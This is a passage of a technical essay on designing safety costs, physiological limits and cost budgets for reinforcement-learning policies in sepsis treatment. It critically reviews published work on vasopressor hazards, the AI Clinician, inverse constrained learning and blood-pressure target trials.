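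Clinicians can also share a mistaken judgment, as they might have about a drug that raised blood pressure but increased deaths. The team should therefore also rank whole stays by total reward, leaving out the final reward for survival, and count how often a patient who survived has a higher total than a similar patient who died. A reward that doesn't match clinicians' judgments probably has a fault in its formula, like SOFA's vasopressor points. If it matches their judgments but doesn't separate survivors from similar patients who died, it measures something that matters less than it appears to at the bedside.

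## Writing clinical harm as a safety cost

Designing a safety cost starts with a list of what could go wrong. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses a method from safety engineering to produce such a list for vasopressors. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers considered how giving the drug could go wrong, using the prompts "omission", "commission" (doing something unintended), "incorrect" and "late". They skipped the prompt "early" because research on giving vasopressors earlier was still under way. They identified six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, and a delay.

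Not all of these hazards can become costs. For the sudden change of dose, the team found 19 possible causes, including a kinked line and a nurse's calculation error. Only five came from how the policy was developed, such as its inputs, reward and training data. A cost function can't prevent a kinked line, and it can't detect the wrong drug if every vasopressor has been converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, as in most of this work. The team has to define each remaining hazard in terms of recorded measurements and doses, then decide how much each occurrence counts.

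### Costs on states, doses and combinations

The definition of a safety cost can refer to the patient's condition, the treatment, both together, or two treatments in a row. Norepinephrine doses here and below are in µg per kilogram per minute.

| What the cost depends on | Example of a step that costs 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State | MAP below 65 | Includes illness that no treatment could have prevented |
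| Dose | Norepinephrine above 1 | Ignores whether the patient needs it |
| State and dose together | MAP below 55, no vasopressor and almost no fluid | Assumes that the right response is known |
| Two consecutive doses | Norepinephrine changes by more than 0.75 | Requires the previous dose as an input |

A state cost penalises a harmful patient state whatever caused it, so clinicians don't have to specify the correct treatment in advance. Wang and colleagues used one for lactate, with a cut-off of 8.5 mmol per litre. Hypotension already present on arrival adds the same cost under every policy, so a team can leave it out and base the cost of each dose on the state that follows it. If the only cost is for low mean arterial pressure (MAP), a policy can keep it down by giving every patient plenty of vasopressor, so the team also needs a cost for the harm the drug does.

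A cost based on dose is the simplest to write, but it can have surprising results. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) assigned a cost of 1 to more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and a cost of 1 to a vasopressor dose above 1. The policy trained under this cost almost stopped using vasopressors, and its highest dose for any patient was 0.0011. Fang and colleagues attributed this to the cost treating 2,001 mL and 3,000 mL alike and ignoring differences in what patients tolerate. Neither fault explains the result, because a vasopressor dose of 0.5 has the same zero cost as a dose of 0.0011. The training method seems to have extended a rule about extreme doses to all doses, so a team has to check the doses a policy recommends as well as its total cost.

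A cost can capture undertreatment only if it depends on both the state and the dose, because giving nothing is correct at a MAP of 80 but dangerous at a MAP of 50. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) uses such a cost, set to 1 when a decision breaks a rule derived from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, such as by giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluid or continuing aggressive fluid after the patient has stabilised. Doctors broke the rules in 7.9% of decisions, a policy trained without the cost in 18.2%, and one trained with it in 7.8%. Adding the cost lowered the policy's estimated value only from 0.591 to 0.582.

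Such a cost also needs updating when medical opinion changes. For example, a fixed rule that puts fluid first could penalise the earlier vasopressor use that the 2026 guideline favours.

### Abrupt dose changes

The body clears half of a norepinephrine dose within seconds or minutes, so changing the infusion affects blood pressure almost immediately. A sharp increase in the dose can cause very high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a sharp decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Staff therefore normally change the dose gradually, which is why Habli and colleagues warned about abrupt changes in the AI Clinician's recommendations.

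Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured how often a treatment policy recommends the largest possible change in vasopressor dose. They adapted the method of Raghu and colleagues, trained a policy on MIMIC-III records and tested it on 2,160 patients. The policy chose among five vasopressor levels with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so the largest possible change was from 0 to 0.786, or back. Doctors made a change of that size at least once in 57 patients (2.6%), while the policy recommended one in 756 (35%).

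Jia and colleagues then gave the network an extra input, the change relative to the previous dose, and added a penalty to the function that training minimises:

$$\lambda_2 \max\left(|\Delta v|-0.75,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. The retrained policy recommended the largest change for 170 patients (7.9%). That is 78% fewer than before retraining, but still three times the number for whom doctors made that change.

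The penalty covers fewer dose changes than it appears to. A policy could recommend a very small dose of 0.04 at one step and the maximum of 0.786 at the next without penalty, because the change of 0.746 is just under the threshold.

The formula may also have contributed little to the improvement. Training relies on the effects of small changes to the network's weights, but these changes usually leave the penalty the same because the recommended dose is one of five fixed values. If the software matches the published formula, the extra input probably produced most of the improvement. The drop in vasopressor prescriptions, from 38% to 24% of steps, would also have helped.

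The retrained policy was smoother but looked considerably less effective. Its estimated value was 8.07, compared with 10.9 for the first policy and 7.16 for the doctors, so it kept only about a quarter of the first policy's estimated advantage over doctors. The values are comparable because the penalty was not part of the reward.

Four-hour steps can also make a gradual change look sudden. A nurse who raises norepinephrine by 0.05 every 15 minutes reaches 0.8 after four hours, which can appear in the data as a single jump. A better cost would use the actual times of pump changes and penalize rises and drops separately, because they cause different harms. It would also exempt the rapid increase needed by a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

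### Counts, depth and duration

A cost of 1 or 0 is easy to explain and check, but it counts a MAP of 64 and a MAP of 45 as equally harmful. Raising MAP from 45 to 60 leaves the cost at 1, so a policy cannot reduce this cost by treating a patient whose MAP it cannot raise to 65.

Bedside monitors record blood pressure often enough for finer measures. Writing $M(u)$ for MAP at time $u$ within a step, a team could use the time below 65, the area below 65, or an area that gives extra weight to deep falls:

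$$\int \mathbb{1}[M(u)<65]\,du \qquad \int \max(0,\,65-M(u))\,du \qquad \int \max(0,\,65-M(u))^2\,du$$

The table applies them to three invented patients over four hours.

| MAP over four hours | Any time below 65 | Hours below 65 | Area (mm Hg × hours) | Squared version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 throughout | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 75 for 3.5 hours, 50 for half an hour | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| 45 throughout | 1 | 4 | 80 | 1,600 |

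The short, deep episode is the least harmful of the three under the time measure, but more harmful than four hours at 64 under both area measures. The choice of measure depends on how quickly harm grows with depth, which is a medical question. Four hours at 64 count as much as 12 minutes at 45 under the plain area measure, and as much as 36 seconds at 45 under the squared version. Clinicians can judge comparisons like these more easily than a formula. The MAP penalty of Drudi and colleagues is an area measure computed from four-hour data.

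Measuring time below a limit can reveal danger that an average hides. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies on ten simulated patients with acute hypotension. Under one policy, MAP averaged 78, within the target range of 65 to 80, yet the patients spent 47% of the time below 65. Very high readings had offset the low ones in the average. But the measure of safe time has only a lower limit, so an hour at a MAP of 110 counts as safe.

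### What four-hour averages hide

For the second patient in the table, the average MAP over the four hours is

$$\frac{3.5\times75+0.5\times50}{4}\approx 71.9$$

A cost computed from this average with a limit of 65 records no hypotension, and neither do the area measures. If her MAP is otherwise 75, the average falls below 65 only if she spends more than an hour and 36 minutes at 50.

Shorter steps help only partly. A two-hour step containing the episode averages 68.8, which still misses it. A one-hour step averages 62.5 and detects it, but only if the whole episode falls within that hour. If the episode is split evenly between two hours, each averages 68.8 and neither detects it.

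The way doses are recorded can make this problem worse. Fang and colleagues, for example, averaged or summed repeated measurements but recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each time step. If a doctor treats the half hour at a MAP of 50 with norepinephrine at 0.5, the record pairs that high dose with the step's average MAP of 71.9. A cost on high doses at normal blood pressure would then penalize this rescue as overtreatment, while the hypotension that prompted it would add nothing to the cost.

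The remedy is to compute the cost from the original monitor readings before grouping them, and to store the result with each step. The policy can still make a decision every four hours, but its training then includes the harm that occurred between decisions.

Most teams have kept the four-hour step. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, listed 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. They then trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall when training used a fixed estimate of doctors' behaviour, but the pattern changed with a different estimate. Sun and Tang rewarded only survival, so their experiment does not measure how much hypotension the longer steps hide.

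Changing the step length also changes what a count means. Four hours of continuous hypotension has a cost of 1 with four-hour steps and 4 with one-hour steps. Measuring the cost in hours avoids this problem.

### Penalising hazards in the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed published attempt to turn hazards into costs in their study of the AI Clinician, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazards, too little and too much of each treatment, and counted these hazards in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

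| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Data points with the condition | Clinicians gave the hazardous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 (3.0%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 mm Hg or less | No fluid | 661 (0.07%) | 356 (53.9%) |
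| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 mm Hg or more, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 (1.0%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Untreated low blood pressure accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians for hazards A, B and D, but the difference for C was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison at a range of blood-pressure cut-offs because doctors do not agree on which one to use.

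They then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the hazards. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the policy. This penalty is large, equal to 15% of the difference in reward between survival and death. Ignoring discounting, avoiding one hazardous decision counts as much as raising the chance of survival by 15 percentage points. The penalty is also the same at a MAP of 54 as at a MAP of 35.

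| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous decisions | Share of 984,269 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

Festor and colleagues concluded that the commonly perceived trade-off between performance and safety was "not really apparent" in their results. They reasonably attribute the drop in estimated value from 99.5 to 90 to the new reward's penalties, which would lower the value even if survival stayed the same. But a drop of 9.5 points could come from one penalty for every three patients, from survival that is almost 5 percentage points lower, or from some of each. Scoring the retrained policy with the original reward would separate the two effects. The estimates also warrant caution because 99.5 on a scale that ends at 100 implies that almost every patient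 with sepsis survives.

The larger weakness is that retraining removed only 1,150 of the original system's 20,079 hazardous decisions, or about 6%. A reduction that small may barely affect the system's performance even if a 60% reduction would lower it substantially, so this experiment is a weak test of the trade-off. Festor and colleagues also wrote that developers could tune the penalties to reach a satisfactory trade-off, which suggests that they expected one.

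It is unclear why such a heavy penalty had so little effect. One possible reason is that the original AI Clinician gave the same recommendation to every patient in each of its 750 groups. If the retrained version did this too, and only a tenth of the patients in a group had a MAP below 55, the average penalty for leaving that group untreated would be 3 points instead of 30. The policy would also have to treat the other nine tenths to avoid that penalty.

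Some of the clinicians' decisions that were counted as errors may not have been errors. Festor and colleagues found that patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, so doctors may have accepted a low reading because the patient was otherwise fairly well. Doctors also raise blood pressure deliberately in some patients with bleeding around the brain, which would count as hazard B. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment, but some dying patients probably remained in the data. Their untreated hypotension would inflate the clinicians' error count and distort what the system learned.

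Other flagged decisions do look like mistakes. Festor and colleagues suggested that some very sick patients may have stayed on a high vasopressor dose by accident after their blood pressure recovered. They also linked hazard D to low urine output, which doctors commonly treat with more fluid even though it may do harm.

These doubts affect the training as well as the comparison with clinicians. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor, probably to avoid hazards A and C. If doctors were right to withhold vasopressors from many of those patients, the policy now recommends the drug for patients who don't need it, and this counts as an improvement because it reduces the number of decisions labeled hazardous. When a definition labels more than half of doctors' decisions in a given situation as hazardous, both the definition and the decisions need checking. A team could have clinicians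 read the notes for a random sample of flagged cases and add exceptions to the definition for the legitimate reasons they find.

### Costs inferred from clinicians' behaviour

Hand-written costs cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list. Festor and colleagues named several that their own costs left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer the limits from clinicians' behaviour. It assumes that clinicians have a good reason when they avoid a treatment that would earn a higher reward.

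*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the general procedure as two alternating parts. One trains a policy, $\hat\pi$, to earn as much reward as it can under the current cost. The other searches for the cost function that best separates this policy from the experts' behaviour, $\pi_E$:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\ \left[J(\hat{\pi},c)-J(\pi_E,c)\right]$$

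Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the total cost $c$ that accumulates under policy $\pi$. Suppose the first policy gives a vasopressor dose above 0.75 in 20% of steps, while doctors do so in 2%. A cost on doses above 0.75 distinguishes the policy from the doctors well, so the next policy has to avoid most of those doses. That policy may differ from doctors in some other way, which the next cost function then penalizes.

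This procedure normally requires running each new policy to see what it does, which nobody can do with patients. The Constraint Transformer of Fang and colleagues uses artificial records instead. It works in four stages:

1. A neural network learns from 14,313 MIMIC-III patients to predict the next dose, the patient's next state and the reward. Its inputs are the patient's history and a target for the total reward still to come.
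2. Fang and colleagues set that target very high. The network then generates ten-step treatment sequences, which they treat as examples of unsafe care.
3. A second network learns to give the generated sequences a high cost and the real ones a low cost. It takes the whole history into account and adds up the costs of the individual steps, $c_t$, using learned weights, $w_t$, so that $C=\sum_t w_t c_t$.
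4. An existing constrained training method finds a policy that earns a high reward while keeping the learned cost within a budget.

The main assumption, made in the second stage, is that the generated sequences are harmful. Nothing in the data marks them as harmful; they are sequences for which the network predicts a very high reward. Such a sequence could be dangerous, but it could also be unusually good treatment, or the result of a wrong prediction about how the patient would respond. It could also score well because of a fault in the reward, which here depended only on SOFA. The learned cost might then correct the fault, but it would no longer measure harm alone.

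Fang and colleagues found that the learned cost was higher where more patients died. It also rose with SOFA and lactate, and when MAP or heart rate left the normal range. These results show that the cost tracks severity of illness, but not that it identifies harmful treatment, because very sick patients could have a high cost even if their treatment was perfect.

To compare policies, the team took equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and ranked them by how far their actual doses were from the policy's recommendations. The score is the percentage of patients in the closer half who survived, so it would be about 50% if closeness to the policy's doses were unrelated to survival. An older method, with no safety cost, scored 51.2%. The table gives the scores for the best of the newer training methods.

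| Safety cost used in training | Survivors among the closer half |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| Hand-written dose limits | 57.8% |
| Cost written by the language model GPT-4 | 56.4% |
| Learned cost | 60.0% |

Even without a safety cost, the newer training method scored nearly 8 percentage points higher than the older method. Adding the learned cost raised the score by another 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Fang and colleagues emphasised the combined improvement of almost 9 points. With another training method, the cost written by GPT-4 scored 57.9%, compared with 54.5% for the learned cost.

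The policy with the learned cost never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.75, whereas doctors gave such doses in 2.3% of cases and the older method recommended them in 7.4%. It also never changed the dose by more than 0.75 in one step. Both results follow from its low doses, which never exceeded 0.11 for any patient. Fang and colleagues give the typical range as 0.1 to 0.2 and considered the policy appropriately cautious. In the AI Clinician's data, however, a quarter of all non-zero doses were above 0.45. Doses capped at 0.11 would leave many patients in septic shock undertreated, and the comparison did not count undertreatment.

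That maximum dose of 0.11 conflicts with another of the paper's figures. A policy that gives no vasopressor has a root-mean-square error of 0.32 against doctors' doses. Adding doses of up to 0.11 could raise the error to 0.43 at most, but the reported error for the paper's policy is 1.13. The maximum and the reported error therefore cannot describe the same policy on the same patients and in the same units. Estimates of the policy's value also disagree, with the policy scoring best of ten by one standard method and worst by another.

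### Bad habits and missing evidence

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clinicians both respect every limit and achieve the best possible reward. Festor and colleagues' counts from the same database make that hard to accept. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in 53.7% of cases with a MAP below 55. An algorithm trained on these records may therefore treat inaction as safe because it is more common than action. If doctors had good reasons to hold back, the inferred cost preserves a judgment that the hand-written rule misses, but if they were short of time or failed to notice, it treats their lapses as the standard of care. The same problem arises with excess fluid.

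The opposite mistake is to forbid something only because nobody tried it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, showed this on a small grid, where simulated experts walked from one corner to the other and could not enter squares of water. Half of the experts preferred grass and half preferred rock. The algorithm sorted the 20 recorded paths by preference and looked for squares that neither group had entered. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked ordinary squares that were not on any expert's route.

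In hospital records, such a square might correspond to a drug combination that was not yet common when the hospital collected the data. Sorting experts by preference could still be useful in medicine, because doctors differ in how readily they use vasopressors, and a difference in style is not a safety limit. But a rule that forbids only what every group avoids will permit any dangerous practice that at least one group follows.

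Yan and colleagues face a milder form of this problem. Their method assigns a cost to entering situations that are rare in the records, and they treat closeness to recorded practice as a proxy for clinical knowledge. They caution that doctors' choices are often safe individually without forming the best long-term strategy. The cost is justified as a measure of missing evidence, but it doesn't indicate whether a rare treatment is harmful, so it cannot replace a cost for hypotension or overdose.

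Inferred costs are more useful for finding hazards than for defining them. A team could compute both a hand-written and an inferred cost for the same recorded decisions and have clinicians review the cases where the two disagree most. They should start with the decisions that have a low inferred cost among the 15,630 that left a MAP below 55 largely untreated, because the patients' notes may explain why the doctor held back.

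## Setting the limit and the budget

After defining a safety cost, a team still has to choose a physiological limit, beyond which a step counts as unsafe, and a cost budget, which is the amount of unsafe time a policy may accumulate. In the rule "on average, no more than two of 18 steps with a MAP below 65", the limit is 65 and the budget is two. The limit is a question of physiology, since it should mark the point at which low pressure starts to harm organs. Setting the budget also means deciding what trade-off people will accept, because a policy that almost never lets blood pressure fall will probably need a lot of norepinephrine. Researchers often fail to keep the two choices separate, for instance when they loosen a limit because the algorithm had trouble with a stricter one.

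### Trials of blood-pressure targets

The best evidence about blood pressure in septic shock comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to different targets. These include SEPSISPAM, reported in *High versus Low Blood-Pressure Target in Patients with Septic Shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014); the 65 Trial, reported in *Effect of Reduced Exposure to Vasopressors on 90-Day Mortality* (Lamontagne, Richards-Belle and colleagues, 2020); and OPTPRESS, reported in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients with septic shock* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025).

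| Trial | Patients | Higher MAP target | Lower MAP target | Deaths, higher target | Deaths, lower target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM | 776 adults in France | 80 to 85 | 65 to 70 | 36.6% at 28 days | 34.0% at 28 days |
| 65 Trial | 2,600 adults aged 65 or over in the UK | Usual care | 60 to 65 | 43.8% at 90 days | 41.0% at 90 days |
| OPTPRESS | 518 adults aged 65 or over in Japan | 80 to 85 | 65 to 70 | 39.3% at 90 days | 28.6% at 90 days |

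In SEPSISPAM the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, but more patients with the higher target developed atrial fibrillation, a disturbed heart rhythm (6.7% compared with 2.8%). In the 65 Trial the lower target shortened the median time on vasopressors from 38 hours to 33. The confidence interval for its effect on mortality ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.1 points more, so serious harm from the lower target is unlikely, but the trial did not prove a benefit. OPTPRESS stopped early because more patients were dying with the higher target. Trials stopped early because of a difference tend to overestimate it, so the true gap may be smaller than 10.7 points.

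The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline keeps a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg as the usual starting target and suggests 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over. This fits the trials, none of which found that a higher target saved lives.

### Why a target makes a poor limit

The trials support aiming for a MAP of about 65, as the guideline does, but they don't show that 64 is dangerous, which is a reason not to copy 65 directly into the safety cost. They compared instructions to doctors, and patients usually ended up above the lower target. In SEPSISPAM, patients in the lower group mostly had a MAP of 70 to 75. In the 65 Trial, the typical MAP on vasopressors was about 67 with the lower target and 73 with usual care. No trial held patients at 50 or 55 to find out where harm begins.

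Using the target as the limit can also push a policy well past the target. Blood pressure fluctuates, so a patient whose MAP averages 65 mm Hg spends about half the time below that level. Suppose a patient's readings are normally distributed around their average, with a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg. The table gives the average MAP a policy would have to maintain to meet different combinations of limit and budget.

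| Limit | At most 10% of time below | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 65 | 75 | 78 | 84 |
| MAP 60 | 70 | 73 | 79 |
| MAP 55 | 65 | 68 | 74 |

A limit of 65 with a budget of 1% requires an average MAP of 84, which matches the target for the group with more deaths in OPTPRESS. A cautious limit and a cautious budget, each reasonable alone, can therefore together lead to a treatment that a trial found harmful. The effect is smaller if the cost uses four-hour averages, which fluctuate less than individual readings. Even so, a team that wants its policy to aim for 65 to 70 should set the limit at 55 or 60, or use a cost that grows as MAP falls further below the limit.

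Patients also differ in the pressure they need. The kidneys and brain adjust their own vessels to keep blood flow steady over a range of pressures, and years of high blood pressure shift that range upwards. Among SEPSISPAM patients with chronic hypertension, 31.7% needed dialysis or a similar treatment with the higher target and 42.2% with the lower one. Later trials did not show the same advantage. In the 65 Trial, patients with chronic hypertension did better, if anything, with the lower target, and OPTPRESS found no benefit from the higher one in this group. It is reasonable to test a separate limit for these patients, but the evidence is too mixed to assume they need one.

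### Three lactate limits

Limits on lactate can differ widely when trials give no guidance. Singer and colleagues' definition of septic shock uses a lactate above 2 mmol per litre, while Wang and colleagues set the safety limit at 8.5 in their continuous-time sepsis paper. Wang and much the same team also built the MedGym simulator. Its sepsis task counts a step as safe if lactate is below 4.0, and its hypotension task adds to the cost once lactate passes 2.0.

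A lactate of 2 helps to identify patients in septic shock, so with a limit of 2, every such patient counts as unsafe from the start and much of the cost reflects how ill patients were on arrival. A limit of 8.5 is too lenient, because a policy can let lactate climb from 2.5 to 8 without adding to the cost, although most doctors would treat that rise as an emergency.

Wang and colleagues justify a lactate limit of 8.5 by citing a 2009 study by Mikkelsen and colleagues that linked higher lactate to more deaths. That study put everyone with a lactate of 4 or more in its highest group, and the risk was already rising between 2 and 4, so it doesn't specifically support 8.5. Their other reason is that 8.5 avoids "overly restrictive behavior during policy optimization". That concern is about the budget, because if a limit of 4 leaves the algorithm too few options, the team can keep that limit and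 allow more time above it. Readers can then see how much high lactate the policy permits.

The 8.5 limit has a large effect on the results. The best policy in the paper scored 100% for safety with a mean lactate of 6.23, about three times the septic-shock criterion. Averages for individual simulated runs were very close to that mean, so practically every run must have spent time above 4.0, the limit MedGym uses. Under that limit, the same policy would have scored close to zero for safety if the whole run were counted.

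A limit that the software checks only at decision times also needs a margin, because lactate can rise between decisions. Wang and colleagues estimate how far the patient's state may move before the next decision and subtract an allowance for that from the limit. For example, if lactate might rise by 1.5, it must be below 7 at each decision to stay below 8.5 throughout. They acknowledge that their estimate takes a shortcut by comparing only the states at the start and end of an interval, so it misses a spike that has gone by the next measurement.

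### Where published budgets come from

Papers tend to justify their limits better than their budgets.

| Source | Limit | Support for the limit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Oxygen saturation 92%; urine 0.5 mL/kg/hour | Sepsis and kidney-injury guidelines | A "clinically acceptable" level |
| Wang and colleagues, continuous-time paper | Lactate 8.5 | The 2009 mortality study | A small probability of ever crossing the limit |
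| Wang and colleagues, MedGym sepsis task | Lactate 4.0 | Lactate's link with deterioration | Average cost of 0.1 per decision |
| Wang and colleagues, MedGym hypotension task | Lactate 2.0; urine 0.5; arterial oxygen 60 mm Hg; MAP above 85 | Standard criteria for lactate and urine | Average cost of 0.8 per decision |

MedGym's value of 0.1, which determines how much harm the policy may allow, appears in a list of training settings next to learning rates and batch sizes. A clinician reading that list would have no reason to notice what the value does.

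The hypotension task's budget of 0.8 needs translating into patients' conditions because the cost it limits is the sum of four dangers, each scored on its own scale. High blood pressure, for example, adds a tenth of the amount by which it exceeds 85, up to a maximum of 2. The table gives the condition that would use up the whole budget if it lasted from the first decision to the last and nothing else was wrong.

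| Danger | Constant condition that costs 0.8 |
|---|---|
| High blood pressure | MAP of 93 |
| High lactate | 3.6 mmol per litre |
| Low urine output | 0.23 mL per kilogram per hour |
| Low arterial oxygen | 12 mm Hg |

A MAP of 93 mm Hg and an arterial oxygen of 12 mm Hg count equally against the budget, although the first is a mild problem and nobody could survive for long with the second. Healthy adults have an arterial oxygen of 75 to 100 mm Hg. A low MAP adds nothing to the cost, so only the reward discourages it, even though the task is about hypotension. Giving each danger its own budget, as the CMDP allows, would prevent a policy from using the allowance for slightly high blood pressure on severe lack of oxygen.

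### Four ways to choose a budget

The clinicians' own rate is the easiest budget to measure. If recorded patients averaged two hypotensive steps in 18, a budget of two is certain to be achievable, because the clinicians achieved it. It also sets a clear minimum standard, that the policy must be no worse than current care on this measure. Yan and colleagues compare policies with clinicians after training, reporting how much a policy changes the share of steps with low oxygen saturation or urine output relative to standard care. But this budget preserves whatever clinicians do badly, and Festor and colleagues counted many very low blood pressures that went largely untreated. It also depends on how sick the hospital's patients are, so it would be too generous if the policy were used at a hospital with milder cases.

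A team can instead ask for an improvement on the clinicians' rate, say 20%. If some hypotension is unavoidable, the rest must fall by more than 20% to meet that target. Suppose that 0.9 of the two hypotensive steps are due to low pressure already present on arrival. Cutting the total from 2 to 1.6 then means removing 0.4 of the 1.1 steps that treatment can affect, or 36%. The team should subtract the unavoidable steps first and apply the target percentage to the rest.

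Trial records are a better guide than observational data to how much hypotension patients can tolerate. In *The relationship between ICU hypotension and in-hospital mortality and morbidity in septic patients*, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018) studied 8,782 patients in 110 American hospitals. The odds of death rose by about 11% for each extra mm Hg by which MAP was below 65, averaged over the stay. A team could decide how many extra deaths it would accept and use this figure to work backwards to a budget. But very sick patients have low blood pressure and also die for other reasons, so the 11% probably overstates what preventing hypotension would achieve. The study also found a higher risk of death at a MAP as high as 85, yet when OPTPRESS raised pressure to that level, more patients died. A team could instead base the budget on the time that patients in the lower group of the 65 Trial spent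 below 65. These older adults tolerated it without a clear rise in deaths, at least when it came with less vasopressor.

The remaining option is to ask clinicians, patients and relatives. Clinicians can say how many hours at a MAP of 60 they would accept to spare a patient a high dose of norepinephrine. Patients and relatives can't be expected to have a view on MAP, but they can compare a higher chance of dialysis with a higher chance of losing fingers. The team therefore has to translate hypotension into outcomes before asking them, which relies on the same uncertain outcome data. Answers will also differ, and averaging them can hide the disagreement. If half of the clinicians choose a budget of one step and half choose four, the team learns more by training a policy for each budget than by training a single policy for the average of 2.5.

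A sensible combination is to treat the clinicians' rate as a ceiling, subtract what looks avoidable, then ask clinicians and patients whether the resulting trade-off is acceptable. Outcome data can serve as a check.

Training should use a lower budget than the agreed one, because the predicted cost may be wrong. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy is very likely to be safe for real patients if the training budget is reduced by a large enough margin. Part of that margin allows for what may happen after a patient reaches a condition that isn't in the records. For a policy that stays within the records for 18 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95, this part alone is about 160 times the largest possible cost of a single step. The total discounted cost can't exceed 20 times that single-step cost, so subtracting the margin would make any budget that constrains the policy negative. A team can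 use the theorem to see what the margin depends on, but has to set its size by testing.

### The price of a stricter budget

Three new hypothetical policies show how the choice of treatment depends on the budget. Each policy covers 18 four-hour steps, or three days, and a step counts as hypotensive if mean arterial pressure (MAP) is below 65 mmHg.

| Policy | Average fall in SOFA | Average hypotensive steps | Extra SOFA improvement per extra hypotensive step |
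|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.2 | 1 | |
| A | 2.1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.4 | 3 | 0.3 |

No policy qualifies if the budget is below 1. Only C qualifies when the budget reaches 1. A budget of 2 also allows A, which is better than C, and a budget of 3 or more also allows B.

The last column, the constraint price, shows how many SOFA points are given up for each hypotensive step avoided. Going from A to C spares each patient an average of one four-hour hypotensive step and gives up 0.9 SOFA points. Going from B to A gives up 0.3 points per step spared. A budget of 2 is therefore right for anyone who values avoiding four hours of hypotension at between 0.3 and 0.9 SOFA points. Someone who values it at 0.2 should prefer B, and someone who values it at 1 should prefer C.

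Part of the increase in SOFA score may come from the points SOFA assigns for vasopressors, because policy C probably avoids hypotension by giving more norepinephrine. If the extra norepinephrine adds an average of 0.4 points to C's final score, C and A differ by only 0.5 points in organ function outside the circulation, and the increase for the last avoided step is 0.5 points. The team should recalculate the increase without the vasopressor points before anyone judges whether avoiding the hypotension is worth it.

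Budgets between whole numbers raise another question. With a budget of 1.5, the policy could be C, which leaves half a step of the allowance unused. The mathematics prefers a mixture in which a random half of patients receive C and the other half A:

$$0.5\times1.2+0.5\times2.1=1.65 \qquad\qquad 0.5\times1+0.5\times2=1.5$$

The first sum is the average fall in SOFA, and the second is the average number of hypotensive steps. A mixture helps only if it combines neighbouring policies. Giving half the patients C and half B also averages two hypotensive steps, but SOFA falls by an average of 1.8, which is worse than giving everyone A.

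A mixture meets the budget only on average across the group. Patients who receive A still average two hypotensive steps, and they receive A only because of a random draw. Such randomization is normal in a trial with consent but hard to defend in routine care when one treatment is expected to be safer. An algorithm can do the same less visibly if its policy assigns probabilities to doses, so that two identical patients may receive different recommendations. A team that doesn't want this can require one fixed recommendation for each state and accept a slightly smaller benefit.

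### What an average hides

A budget of two hypotensive steps, or about eight hours of low pressure, limits the average across patients but not the total for any one patient. If eight patients out of nine have no hypotensive steps and the ninth is hypotensive for all 18, the average is two. The policy meets its budget even though the ninth patient spends three days with a MAP below 65.

MedGym's results look much like this. When Wang and colleagues trained a constrained policy with fixed decision times on a model of the average patient, it kept lactate below 4.0 for an average of 89% of steps, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. If every simulated patient had been either always below 4.0 or always above it, the standard deviation would have been 31. A small group of patients must therefore have accounted for most of the unsafe time. Some of them may have had a high lactate that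 no treatment could lower, but the average doesn't separate them from patients whom the policy treated badly.

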